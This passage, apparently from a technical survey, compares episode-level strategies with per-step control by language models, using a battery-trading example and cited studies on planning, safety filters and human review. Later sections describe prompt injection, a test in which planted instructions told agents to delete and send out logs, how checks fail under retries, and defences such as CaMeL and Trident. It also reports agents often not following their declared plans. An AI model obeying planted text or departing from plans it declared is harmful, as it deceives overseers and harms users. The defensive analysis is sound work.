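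The same limits can exclude the best strategy. The battery's earlier schema allowed no selling price below €0.15 per kWh, or €150 per MWh. It would have rejected the €90 selling price in the worked example, and the battery would have sold nothing at €95, €110 or €100. *MetaStrategy* also acknowledges that its schema "may exclude useful strategies". A schema with a single selling price cannot express "sell at €90 in the morning but wait for €120 in the evening".

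A very narrow schema may also mean that the task doesn't need a language model. The battery's three fields allow about 5.7 million combinations, few enough for a computer to try every one on the recorded prices. The model can improve on this search only if it uses information that those prices don't contain, such as a forecast of strong wind or news of a power station closing for repairs.

A program could handle the morning and evening prices separately, along with many other cases. But tests check it only in the situations they include. If the program has a special rule for prices above €500 and no test day had a price that high, the operator can't tell from the results whether the rule works.

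In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar trade-off in robot programs. They gave 12 models functions ranging from high-level ones that people had designed, such as one that finds and grasps an object, to the basic functions underneath. Average success rose with each step towards the high-level functions, but they ruled out some useful programs, such as ones that try another way of finding an object when the first fails.

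Designers can also let a model make some of the decisions during the episode. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote and tested tools that each carried out a complete robot movement, such as picking up an object and putting it somewhere else. The tools then stayed fixed, and another model chose which to use next after seeing the result of the last one. This approach completed 56% of tasks, compared with 24% for a program written in advance that used the same tools.

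### What the executor must already be able to do

A strategy can use only what the executor can measure and carry out. An executor with no price forecast can't follow "Sell before the evening peak ends". Ahmed and colleagues' Atari programs depended on separate software that turned each image into a list of objects. Liang and colleagues note that their robot couldn't follow a command about whether a path was "bumpy", because no vision model at the time could recognise that.

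The executor also needs reliable basic skills. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the model's program gives a target position, and established motion-planning software finds joint angles that reach it without a collision. People with robotics experience wrote programs with the same basic functions that succeeded in 88.5% of trials, so the functions were good enough for the tasks. No model matched that rate in one attempt, though the comparison is uneven because the people could test and correct their programs first.

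Finally, the executor needs a fallback action for when the strategy gives no usable instruction. If the price feed fails, for example, the battery's rule has no price to compare with €40 or €90. Each strategy also needs an expiry time. *MetaStrategy* returns to its default settings when a stored strategy has expired. Without an expiry time, a battery whose operator lost contact with the model in April could still be trading in July on thresholds based on April's prices.

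## Which does better in tests, and how often should a strategy be revised?

An expiry time limits how old a strategy can get, but operators still have to decide whether to use strategies at all and, if so, how often the model should write a new one. Tests that keep the task fixed and change only the model's role have had mixed results. GPT-4o solved 78% of the planning tasks described earlier by writing whole plans and 40% by acting step by step. But in two studies from 2026, capable models did best when they chose every action, partly because the executors that otherwise chose the actions were weaker.

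### Choosing the actions or advising a faster model

Lai, Li and Liu (2026), in *Think Once, Act Fast*, tried the same language models in two roles. In one, the model chose every action from a list of legal ones. In the other, it advised a decision model, the faster kind that returns probabilities instead of text. Their system, JevRSI, lets the language model write three kinds of module for the decision model:

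- A procedure is a short rule in words, such as "turn the lamp on before examining the object".
- A state memory is a program that tracks where the agent has been and what it has finished.
- A world model is a program that predicts what each legal action would do. The software prints the prediction next to the action in the list.

The decision model keeps acting while the language model works in the background. The language model reviews a run when the decision model's confidence in an action falls below 0.5, and revises the world model after a wrong prediction. The decision model can ignore the language model's advice, so it is an executor with some freedom.

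The tests used ALFWorld, a simulated household; BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as fetching a red key before going to a yellow box; and TextCraft, in which the agent makes items from recipes. The language models first developed their modules over 200 training episodes per environment. Each cell in the table gives two success rates, the first for tasks similar to the training ones and the second for tasks with unfamiliar rooms, new instructions or longer recipes.

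| Who chooses the actions | ALFWorld | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.6% / 96.3% | 99.3% / 100% | 100% / 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.7% / 82.8% | 72.7% / 92.0% | 100% / 62.0% |
| StartLux-27B, a decision model, alone | 45.7% / 45.5% | 36.0% / 40.0% | 100% / 62.7% |
| StartLux-27B with DeepSeek's modules | 86.4% / 85.8% | 65.3% / 68.7% | 100% / 64.0% |

The language models had the same kind of modules available when they chose the actions themselves, so the difference comes mainly from which system chose the actions. On ALFWorld, StartLux with DeepSeek's modules scored 3 to 6 percentage points higher than DeepSeek did when choosing its own actions, but on BabyAI it scored 7 and 23 points lower.

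GPT-6.1 Sol did far better when it acted itself than when it wrote modules for StartLux-27B, which solved only 55.0% of the familiar ALFWorld tasks and 50.7% of the familiar BabyAI tasks with them. One reason may be that GPT started few rounds of module development, with only 10 on BabyAI compared with 49 for DeepSeek and 67 for Qwen3.8-27B. An operator therefore can't assume that the best controller also writes the best strategies.

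The decision models averaged 0.08 to 0.58 seconds per decision, compared with 2.14 to 15.58 seconds for the language models. On the familiar TextCraft tasks, the evaluation cost about $0.36 with JevRSI, 93% less than the $5.38 with GPT-6.1 Sol, and both had a 100% success rate. But StartLux-27B solved all of those tasks without any modules, so that saving came from using a cheaper model, not from the advice.

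The decision model needed less help as training went on. On ALFWorld, the language model stepped in 22 times in the first half of training and 3 times in the second. On BabyAI, the number fell only from 126 to 75. All three environments wait for an answer, so the decision models' speed did not improve their scores. Speed would matter for a robot, though even 0.08 seconds barely fits within the 0.1 seconds between actions for a controller that acts ten times a second.

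### When the language model only plans

*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) separated planning from execution more strictly. In its simulation, an automated attacker moves from computer to computer to reach and disrupt a server. Every five steps, a planner picks the part of the network to defend. At every step, an executor places a decoy there, isolates a computer or does nothing.

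The study compared three arrangements. In the first, programs trained by reinforcement learning, separately for each network size, filled both roles. In the second, a language model replaced only the planner. In the third, a language model filled both roles without any training for the task. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The first figure is the share of steps in which the attacker took over another computer, and the second is the share in which it disrupted the server. Lower is better for both.

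| Network | Trained planner and executor | Llama plans, trained executor | Llama plans and executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 computers | 5.32% / 1.22% | 7.15% / 16.45% | 1.15% / 0.10% |
| 100 computers | 14.88% / 5.10% | 11.95% / 3.20% | 1.40% / 0.05% |
| 1,010 computers | 17.95% / 15.20% | 11.75% / 9.25% | 1.00% / 0.00% |

With Llama as the planner only, the defence improved somewhat on the larger networks but became much worse on the smallest. With Llama in both roles, the attacker almost never reached its goal.

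When used only as planners, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B had identical results on every measure on the largest network. Either they all chose the same parts of the network, or the executor did much the same thing whatever they chose. In both cases a better planner did not help, which suggests that the trained executor was the bottleneck.

Doppalapudi and colleagues didn't test a trained planner with a language model as executor, so their results don't show whether Llama's planning contributed to its success. They also used a single random seed. Using a language model as executor helped only when the model was good enough. On the largest network, with the small Llama 3.2 3B in both roles, the attacker disrupted the server in 14.10% of steps, barely less often than with the trained programs. With a 70-billion-parameter model specialised in cybersecurity, the rate was only a little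 lower, at 11.60%.

A language model that both plans and executes defends better than one that only plans, but it runs 120 times over 100 steps instead of 20.

### Do agents carry out the plans they declare?

When a step-by-step agent's plan is only text in its prompt, nothing makes the model follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three mid-sized open models followed their plans on household tasks (ALFWorld), website tasks (WebArena and Mind2Web) and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified).

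A program compared each run with its plan and counted the plan as followed only if the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order, though the agent could take other actions in between. On ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, the agents followed between 12% and 45% of their plans, depending on the model. On WebArena, they followed 42% to 68%.

The agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Part of this decline comes from the scoring, because skipping a single step counts as a failure and longer plans have more steps to skip. The measure is also rough. On 100 sampled runs, the program agreed only modestly with two human judges, though about as well as the judges agreed with each other.

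Oota and colleagues then wrote code that enforces a plan's structure. The model could declare one of four forms:

- A predefined plan stays fixed from start to finish.
- A sequential plan allows revision after each step.
- A hierarchical plan splits the task into subgoals, which an orchestrator hands to separate workers.
- A search makes several plans, carries out each one independently and keeps the run that a judge prefers.

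The table shows success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Tasks | No plan | Plan only in the prompt | Code enforces the form the model chose | Code enforces the best single form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% (search) |

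Putting a plan in the prompt made little difference. Enforcing the plan's structure helped a great deal on ALFWorld, less on SWE-bench, and not at all on Mind2Web. The last column makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers picked the best form after seeing the results and search gets several attempts at each task. When they gave the agent without a plan three attempts and the same judge, search still led by 12 to 38 percentage points on ALFWorld and 15 to 23 on WebArena.

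The models chose forms no better than a policy that picked each form equally often but ignored the task. On ALFWorld, the score another model gave a plan in advance was almost unrelated to whether the run succeeded. An operator who wants the battery to follow a strategy should therefore have code carry it out, and should judge the strategy by simulated results rather than by how sensible it looks.

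### A strategy before every action

A stated strategy can be useful even when no code enforces it. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) had a model write a short strategy before every action and then choose an action that fit it. This is per-step control, and the strategy is meant to make training more varied.

A model learns nothing from reinforcement learning on a task if every attempt fails. The usual remedy is to make its choices more random, but the resulting actions often differ only superficially. In one phone task, the model had to change a new file's extension through a drop-down menu. In sixteen ordinary attempts at this step, it always missed the menu and tapped in nearly the same place, on the extension in the file name. When it wrote varied strategies before acting, its taps spread over the dialogue box and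 some hit the menu.

The method therefore uses more randomness when generating the strategy than when generating the action. During training, the model also receives some of its earlier strategies for the same task, with an instruction to avoid the flaws of those that failed or to build on those that worked.

The table shows success rates on tasks that the models had not seen in training.

| Tasks | Before training | Ordinary training | Strategy-guided training |
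|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Phone apps | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Household robot (simulated) | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Calls to app services | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

The models with ordinary training also wrote a strategy before each action, which helped them only slightly. The rest of the gain came from the variety of strategies during training. The untrained model solved 69% of the programming tasks used in training at least once in 2,048 attempts. The success rate on these tasks reached 64% with ordinary training and 73% with strategy-guided training, so strategy-guided training taught the model to solve some problems that the untrained model never solved.

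These models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and a version with 0.6 billion hardly benefited. Szot and colleagues acknowledge that writing a strategy at every step slows each response, and they suggest writing a new one only when necessary.

### Planning never, always or every few steps

*Learning When to Plan* tests planning frequency most directly. The agents played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The model chose every action, with its latest plan in the prompt. The table shows the average share of the available reward the agents earned and the number of tokens they wrote per game.

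| Model | When it plans | Reward | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | When it chooses to | 0.387 | 1,714 |

For the large model, planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every fourth step and scored lower. The game doesn't advance until the player acts, so delay can't explain the lower score. *Learning When to Plan* attributes it to instability, meaning that the agent keeps changing its plan. In a second game, which involves finding a route through a partly hidden network, the agent that planned at every step was the most likely to go straight back to the place it had just left. Agents that never planned also did this often.

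Planning every four steps gave a modest gain of 0.036 and used about 20 times as many tokens as not planning. The best frequency also varied. In the route-finding game, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when it never planned or planned about once at the start, perhaps because the game was easy for it. All of these models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which may need fewer written plans or switch plans less often.

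Telling a model to "plan only when necessary" didn't work, because it tended to plan either always or never. Two stages of training taught the 8-billion-parameter model when to plan. It first imitated 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps, then improved through reinforcement learning. Without the imitation stage, the agent that could plan scored 0.210, less than the 0.274 of one that never planned. With both stages, the small model slightly outscored the large one and wrote 85% fewer tokens than the large model did at its best setting.

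How long a plan stays useful depends on how detailed it is and how fast the world changes. A general plan, such as controlling the centre of a chessboard, lasts longer than a list of moves but gives less guidance.

Oota and colleagues compared fixed plans with plans that the model could revise after each step, using code to enforce both. The revisable plan did better in seven of the twelve combinations of model and task set, and the fixed plan did better in the other five. On ALFWorld, revision helped all three models, by 4 to 11 percentage points. On SWE-bench, it lowered the success rate of two models by 6 to 8 points. More frequent revision is therefore not reliably better, even when the environment waits for the model.

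### How far to commit when part of the state is hidden

A long plan is riskier when the model has to guess some of the facts. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which the agent must fetch a coin from one of nine rooms. The agent knows which room holds the coin but not how the rooms connect.

A conservative planner uses only what it has seen, so it plans as far as the next unexplored room, looks around and then extends the plan. An aggressive planner guesses the missing connections, plans all the way to the coin and writes a new plan only when the game rejects a move. In some tests, the aggressive planner also received hints, for example that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of the layouts.

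Nearly every planner found the coin in the end. The table gives averages per problem for Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B together.

| Planner | Failed attempts | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Aggressive, no hints | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Aggressive, with hints | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Aggressive with hints, then conservative after failures | 1.1 | 2.9 |

Guessing without hints saved few calls and caused many failures. Guessing with hints saved more than 40% of the calls but still failed more than once per problem. Switching to the conservative approach after some failures avoided some of the failures but lost part of the saving.

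The trade-off grew with distance to the coin. At two moves, the conservative planner needed about three calls, and the aggressive planner without hints failed about twice. At five or six moves, the conservative planner needed more than six calls, and the aggressive one failed more than four times.

In a household test without hints, the models could rely on common sense about where people keep things. DeepSeek-Flash needed 5.7 calls and had 1.3 failed attempts as a conservative planner, compared with 3.8 calls and 2.8 failed attempts as an aggressive one. This suggests that models can use ordinary knowledge in the same way as hints.

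The hints in the coin game were accurate because the researchers calculated them from the test problems. With wrong hints, the aggressive approach would probably do worse, especially since the models treated likely connections almost as facts. The conservative planner never received the hints, so the study can't separate the effect of the hints from the effect of committing to a long plan.

Huang and colleagues recommend long commitments when the model has reliable knowledge and failures have minor consequences, and short commitments when its knowledge is poor or failures have serious ones. A rejected move in their game only produced an error message, whereas one infeasible action ended the run in the earlier planning tests.

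### Action chunking in robotics

The same choice arises on a much shorter time scale for robots that learn by imitation. In action chunking, a learned policy outputs several actions at once. Tony Zhao, Vikash Kumar and colleagues popularised the technique in 2023 with ACT, a system for a low-cost two-armed robot that acts 50 times a second. No language model is involved, but the policy commits to several actions in advance, like a planner that writes several steps.

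In tests, the average success rate rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with blocks of 100 actions, or two seconds of movement, then fell slightly with even longer blocks. Blocks probably help because the policy makes fewer separate decisions, so it has fewer chances to drift away from the situations in its training data. They also help it reproduce pauses in the human demonstrations, which are hard to learn from the current image alone.

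However, a robot in the middle of a block doesn't react to anything new. ACT can reduce this problem by predicting a new block at every step and averaging the overlapping predictions for the current moment. A robot can therefore plan several steps ahead and still revise its plan often, as long as each prediction is fast.

### A model of the best interval

A simple calculation shows why an intermediate interval between revisions can be best. Suppose the software revises the strategy every k steps, and each revision carries a penalty c. At each step, there is a chance q that the situation changes and makes the strategy outdated. Each step taken with an outdated strategy adds a penalty L.

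The strategy is current at the first step after a revision. After j more steps, the chance that nothing has changed is (1 − q)^j, so the chance that the strategy is outdated is 1 − (1 − q)^j. Adding this up over the k steps, from j = 0 to j = k − 1, gives the expected number of outdated steps:

k − (1 − (1 − q)^k) / q.

Multiplying by L, adding c and dividing by k gives the average cost:

cost per step = c/k + L × [1 − (1 − (1 − q)^k) / (kq)].

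The first term falls as revisions become rarer, and the second rises. When changes are rare within one interval, the part in square brackets is close to q(k − 1)/2, because a change comes about halfway through the interval on average. The total is then lowest near

k = √(2c / (qL)).

For c = L = 1 and q = 0.02, this gives an interval of 10 steps.

| Steps between revisions | Cost per step |
|---|---|
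| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.22 |
| 96 | 0.56 |

The curve is fairly flat around its lowest point. Halving or doubling the interval raises the cost by less than a third, so rough estimates of c, q and L are good enough. Compared with revising every ten steps, revising at every step raises the cost more than fivefold, and using one strategy for all 96 steps triples it.

For the battery, a 0.02 chance of an important change in each quarter hour means about two such changes a day. We assume that each step run on an outdated strategy loses €0.19, the cost of one wrongly idle step in the earlier example. If a revision costs only one cent for the model call, the formula gives an interval of about two steps, or half an hour. If simulating and approving each new strategy brings the cost to €1, the interval becomes 23 steps, or nearly six hours. The cost of checking a strategy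 can therefore affect the interval far more than the price of the call.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Changes are equally likely at every step and independent of one another. Real price spikes tend to come in clusters.
- An outdated strategy costs the same at every step and stays outdated until the next revision. In practice, a small change may cost almost nothing, and prices may return to normal without any revision.
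- The new strategy arrives at once. With a slow model, it can be out of date on arrival, as in the real-time games described earlier.
- Every revision produces a strategy that suits the current situation, and revising does no harm in itself.

The Crafter results conflict with the last assumption, because planning at every step lowered the reward even apart from the cost of tokens. One way to account for this is to add the average harm from an unnecessary strategy change to c, which lengthens the best interval.

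### Revising when something happens

A fixed schedule calls the model even when nothing has changed, and it delays the response to a change until the next scheduled call. Software can instead monitor for changes and call the model only when it detects one. If it detects every change immediately, the cost per step is q × c. With the numbers in the table, that is 0.02, about a ninth of the cost of the best fixed interval.

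Real triggers are slower and sometimes wrong. If the software notices a change after d steps and raises a false alarm with probability f at each step, the cost per step is roughly

q × (c + L × d) + f × c.

With a delay of three steps and false alarms at 5% of steps, this comes to 0.13, still below the fixed interval's 0.19. If false alarms occurred at more than about 11% of steps, the fixed interval would have the lower figure.

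The systems in this section use different triggers for revision. JevRSI reacts to low confidence and wrong predictions, while the aggressive planner in the coin game waits for a rejected move, which can be slow. In a fifth of the aggressive planning rounds, a move led to a different room from the one the plan named, but the agent kept following the plan. Nearly all of those rounds later ended in a rejected move. Comparing each observation with the plan's prediction would have revealed the wrong guess sooner.

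Rejected actions would rarely trigger a revision of the battery's threshold strategy, because the executor can always do nothing. The battery's operator needs triggers based on the strategy's assumptions, such as a price outside the range in the simulations, a new weather forecast, or a profit far below the simulated one. A minimum gap between revisions would stop a volatile afternoon from causing a call to the model every quarter hour. Revising at a fixed interval is still useful as a backup, because some changes won't set off any triggers.

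## Is an episode-level strategy safer?

How long a strategy stays in force affects safety as well as profit, because a wrong one does damage until something replaces it. On the other hand, an operator can check one strategy before the day starts far more easily than 96 separate actions. "Safer" can mean at least five things here:

- The system executes fewer infeasible actions.
- The worst losses are smaller.
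- People can review the model's decision more easily before it takes effect.
- Misleading text that arrives during the run has less influence.
- The system responds better to surprises.

### Fewer infeasible actions

With a threshold strategy, the model never outputs an action. The executor calculates each one from the meter reading, so it doesn't tell a full battery to charge. Under per-step control, the model can misread the charge at any of the 96 steps, but it does receive the current value. A model that writes a list of 96 settings the day before doesn't have that information. If the battery then takes in less energy than planned at noon, it may not hold enough for all of the evening's planned sales.

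A feasibility wrapper removes this difference. If its rules and readings are right, the battery executes no infeasible actions under either arrangement.

Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRun*, measured how much deterministic code contributes in a system that writes training plans for runners. The model translates a request into calls to a few fixed functions, such as "make day 3 an interval session". A constraint solver, a program that searches for solutions satisfying a set of rules, then builds the plan. The rules allow at most two intense sessions a week, never on consecutive days, and these may make up no more than 10% of the distance. The rules also limit each run and the weekly total. If the solver finds no plan, the model can revise its calls, with up to five rounds in all.

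The table shows the share of 400 plans that satisfied every rule.

| Model | Model writes the plan | Model writes its own planning code | Model calls the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.5% | 96.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.8% | 96.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.5% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Average | 79.1% | 97.6% | 100% |

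In one example, a runner asked for 50 km a week with one fast session. A model that wrote the plan itself scheduled only 35 km a week, so its 5 km fast run made up 14.3% of the distance and broke the 10% limit on fast running every week. The solver's plan had the same fast run in a 50 km week, where it made up 10%.

All three methods produce a whole plan in advance, so comparing them shows how much the solver helps, but not whether strategies are safer than per-step control. The solver made little difference for GPT-5, which broke a rule in only about one plan in 400 without it. "Safe" here means a plan follows rules adapted from a coaching book. Chen and colleagues tested only requests that at least one safe plan could meet.

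### The same wrapper sets the same limit on harm

Engineers can design a safety filter separately from the main controller, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove when the filter's guarantee is independent of the controller too. At each step t, the filter works out a set of permitted actions. Let αₜ be an upper limit on the chance that this set contains an unsafe action, and let η be the chance that the analysis behind the filter and its fallback fails. Over T steps,

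chance of breaking a safety rule ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η.

This formula gives the same limit whether a language model, an executor or an attacker proposes the actions. If every αₜ is 0.001% and η is 0.01%, the limit for a 96-step day is 0.106%. The limit holds only if the controller has no other way to reach the equipment and can't influence which actions the filter permits.

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) tested one filter with seven controllers in a simulated file system. The controllers were a scripted agent and three small Qwen2.5 models, with each model run at two levels of randomness. For each controller, 39 of the 150 episodes contained a hidden instruction to delete important logs and send them out. Without the filter, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from 0% to 84.7% across controllers. With the filter, none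 of the 1,050 episodes ended unsafely.

The controllers still differed greatly in usefulness. The filter raised one 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%, because a blocked action made the model go back for a confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model, in its non-random setting, never completed the task. All the language models chose one action at a time, so the experiment did not test strategies directly, but the proof covers any rule for choosing the next action, including an executor's.

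If the battery's wrapper enforces only the power and charge limits, a per-step controller could lose €16 through feasible actions by filling the battery in the morning at €0.24 per kWh and emptying it in the afternoon at €0.08. A strategy within the limits of the earlier example couldn't make these trades, because it never buys above €0.06 or sells below €0.07. But the operator could put the same price limits in the wrapper, which would also prevent a per-step controller from making them.

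A bounded strategy therefore adds safety only if it rules out harmful behaviour that the wrapper allows, or if it makes review practical. The battery's three fields allow far fewer strategies than there are sequences of 96 separate choices, so testing every strategy is practical. The worst possible loss may not shrink, though, because the worst behaviour may still be allowed.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, rates models that only adjust the parameters of an already certified controller as having the best trade-off between guarantees and capability. It rates models that issue actions directly as having the weakest guarantees. The guarantees in the first case come from the certified controller. Putting a certified filter around a model that issues actions directly would narrow the gap.

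A wrapper that checks actions one at a time can be less strict than it looks, because it can approve every part of a harmful sequence. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of payments that each stay below a cap but together exceed it. The wrapper therefore also needs limits on running totals.

The other weakness comes from retries. Wan and colleagues consider a check that wrongly approves 5% of unsafe actions. If a model proposes ten unsafe actions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the check makes the same error on every attempt, retries add no risk. Strategies face the same problem when the software simulates many candidates, because each bad candidate is another chance for one to pass.

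### One large error or many small ones

Two arrangements with the same average loss can carry very different risks. Suppose a per-step controller gets each of the 96 steps wrong with an independent probability of 1%, and each wrong step costs 1. The expected loss is 96 × 0.01 = 0.96. The number of wrong steps follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of losing 6 or more is

1 − Σ (96 choose i) × 0.01^i × 0.99^(96 − i), summed from i = 0 to 5,

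which is about 0.043%, or one day in 2,300.

Now suppose the model writes one strategy for the day, with a 1% chance that it is wrong. A wrong strategy causes a loss of 1 at every step. The expected loss is still 0.96, but 99% of days have no loss, compared with 38% under per-step control, and 1% of days have a loss of 96. The operator should expect three or four such losses a year.

A daily strategy also gives the operator several ways to reduce the risk:

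- Simulation can reject a wrong strategy before it runs.
- A loss limit halts trading once the day's loss reaches a set amount.
- A stop rule halts trading on other evidence that the strategy is wrong, such as three losing steps in a row.

The table assumes that simulation catches 90% of wrong strategies and never rejects a good one, and that a halted or rejected strategy causes no further loss.

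| Arrangement | Expected loss | Chance of losing 6 or more | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step control, independent errors | 0.96 | 0.043% | 96 |
| One strategy | 0.96 | 1% | 96 |
| One strategy with simulation | 0.096 | 0.1% | 96 |
| One strategy with a loss limit of 10 | 0.10 | 1% | 10 |
| One strategy with simulation and the loss limit | 0.01 | 0.1% | 10 |
| One strategy that stops after three losing steps | 0.03 | 0% | 3 |

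The loss limit and the stop rule work well here because a wrong strategy fails repeatedly, so its first few losses reveal the problem. Both rules would hardly change the expected loss of the per-step controller, because its errors are scattered and it makes three in a row on only about one day in 10,000.

Real losses are harder to recognise. A battery spends money whenever it charges, even when its strategy is good, so a limit on cash losses alone would stop it on a night when electricity is cheap. The limit must also include the value of the stored energy. Neither a loss limit nor simulation can undo a large loss that occurs in a single step, and simulation misses errors that appear only at unusual prices.

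Stopping also gives up whatever the rest of the run would have achieved. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) compares safeguards for language models that drive a simulated car. A safeguard that ended the run when it predicted danger had the lowest failure rate, but the paper describes this as a way to "cheat", because a run that has ended can't fail. The paper's own safeguard takes over with a recovery manoeuvre and tries to continue. A battery operator should count the profit lost after each stop.

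The comparison also depends on the assumption that per-step errors are independent. The same model makes all 96 decisions, often from similar prompts, and earlier mistakes can lead to later ones. If any two steps have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the day's loss, a measure of how widely it varies, is

√(96 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 95ρ)).

This is 0.97 for independent errors, 3.2 when ρ is 0.1, 6.8 when ρ is 0.5, and 9.6 when ρ is 1, the same as for the single strategy. If, for example, half of the expected errors come from misjudging the whole day, per-step control has a 0.5% chance of losing 96, half the strategy's 1%. A loss limit is then useful for per-step control too.

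### Review before anything happens

With an episode-level strategy, an operator can read three numbers and a simulation report in the evening. Under per-step control, someone would have to approve an action every 15 minutes, day and night. In interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), one participant said that checking every step would be more trouble than doing the task themselves. Six of the eight participants said they were still unsure when to check, even when they could take control at any moment.

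Frequent approval requests can also make each check worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for approval more often can make a system less safe, because a tired reviewer starts to approve everything. User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity both consider approval fatigue a core weakness, and lists reviewing plans before execution as one alternative.

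Reviewing a plan also has problems. *Waypoint* (2026) cites research in which reading a plausible plan increased misplaced trust. It also reports that engineers at one company approved 82% of a model's coding plans, but notes that approval doesn't show how carefully the engineers read them. In the three user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors in an agent's record. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy.

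Even a short strategy can be hard to judge by reading. *MetaStrategy* points out that small fields combine into a very large number of possible strategies, and that later settings can reinforce or override earlier ones. A battery operator may approve a selling price of €0.20 and a reserve of 60 kWh because each seems reasonable, without noticing that together they leave little energy to sell in the evening. A single action is easier to judge in one respect, since "sell 6.25 kWh now at €0.24" has a known result, while a strategy's result depends on unknown future prices.

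With per-step control, the wrapper could request approval only for rare and costly actions, such as selling the reserve, and apply fixed limits to the rest.

### Misleading text during the run

Someone can plant instructions in emails or web pages to change the behaviour of a model that reads them. This attack is called prompt injection. A per-step battery controller that reads a news feed gives an attacker 96 chances a day. An episode-level strategy gives fewer chances, but if the model reads the same feed before writing it, one successful attack can affect the whole day.

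The protection comes from having the model decide on the plan before it reads anything untrusted. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to send today's schedule to one's boss. The model first fixes two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss's address. Text planted in the calendar can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still alter what the email says.

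*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a related guarantee for agents with a fixed plan. A monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an attacker could misuse through planted text, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted content. Suppose an agent's plan is to look up an account number, read an email and write a summary. If the email tells the agent to open a web address that includes the account number, the request fails because the monitor has already withdrawn web access.

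The proof assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single call, and it covers information leaks but not other kinds of harm. It doesn't cover an agent that chooses every call, because there is no fixed plan to compare the agent's behaviour with. The protection can also block useful actions. For example, if the monitor withdraws the ability to send email, the agent can't reply to the message it has just read. This isn't a fault under Dongol's security test, so designers have to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

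The loss of flexibility can be severe. *Trident* tests agents on 45 tasks, and in 43 of them part of the plan depends on text that the agent must read, such as a caterer's email with requests to carry out. CaMeL, which writes its whole program before reading the text, completed only 7.4% of tasks with GPT-4.1 and 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 when there was no attack. The table shows the results under attack.

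| System | GPT-4.1: tasks completed | GPT-4.1: successful attacks | Sonnet 4.5: tasks completed | Sonnet 4.5: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 68.1% | 58.9% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0% | 8.8% | 0% |
| *Trident*, user approves every request | 54.2% | 4.1% | 64.4% | 3.4% |

CaMeL's problem came partly from its fixed program and partly from its security policy, which blocked a harmless call in 574 of its 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1 because the call depended on untrusted text.

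*Trident* lets the agent revise its plan but limits the information it can get from such text. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and returns answers from a fixed set, such as yes or no. The planning model never receives the text itself. The software counts the information in these answers and in any error signals. If the total is 20 bits, an attacker can select among at most 2^20, or about a million, possible runs, and every call must still pass a policy that the attacker can't change. The user received about one approval request per run. No attack on these tasks would have succeeded if the user had rejected every request that showed the attacker's call.

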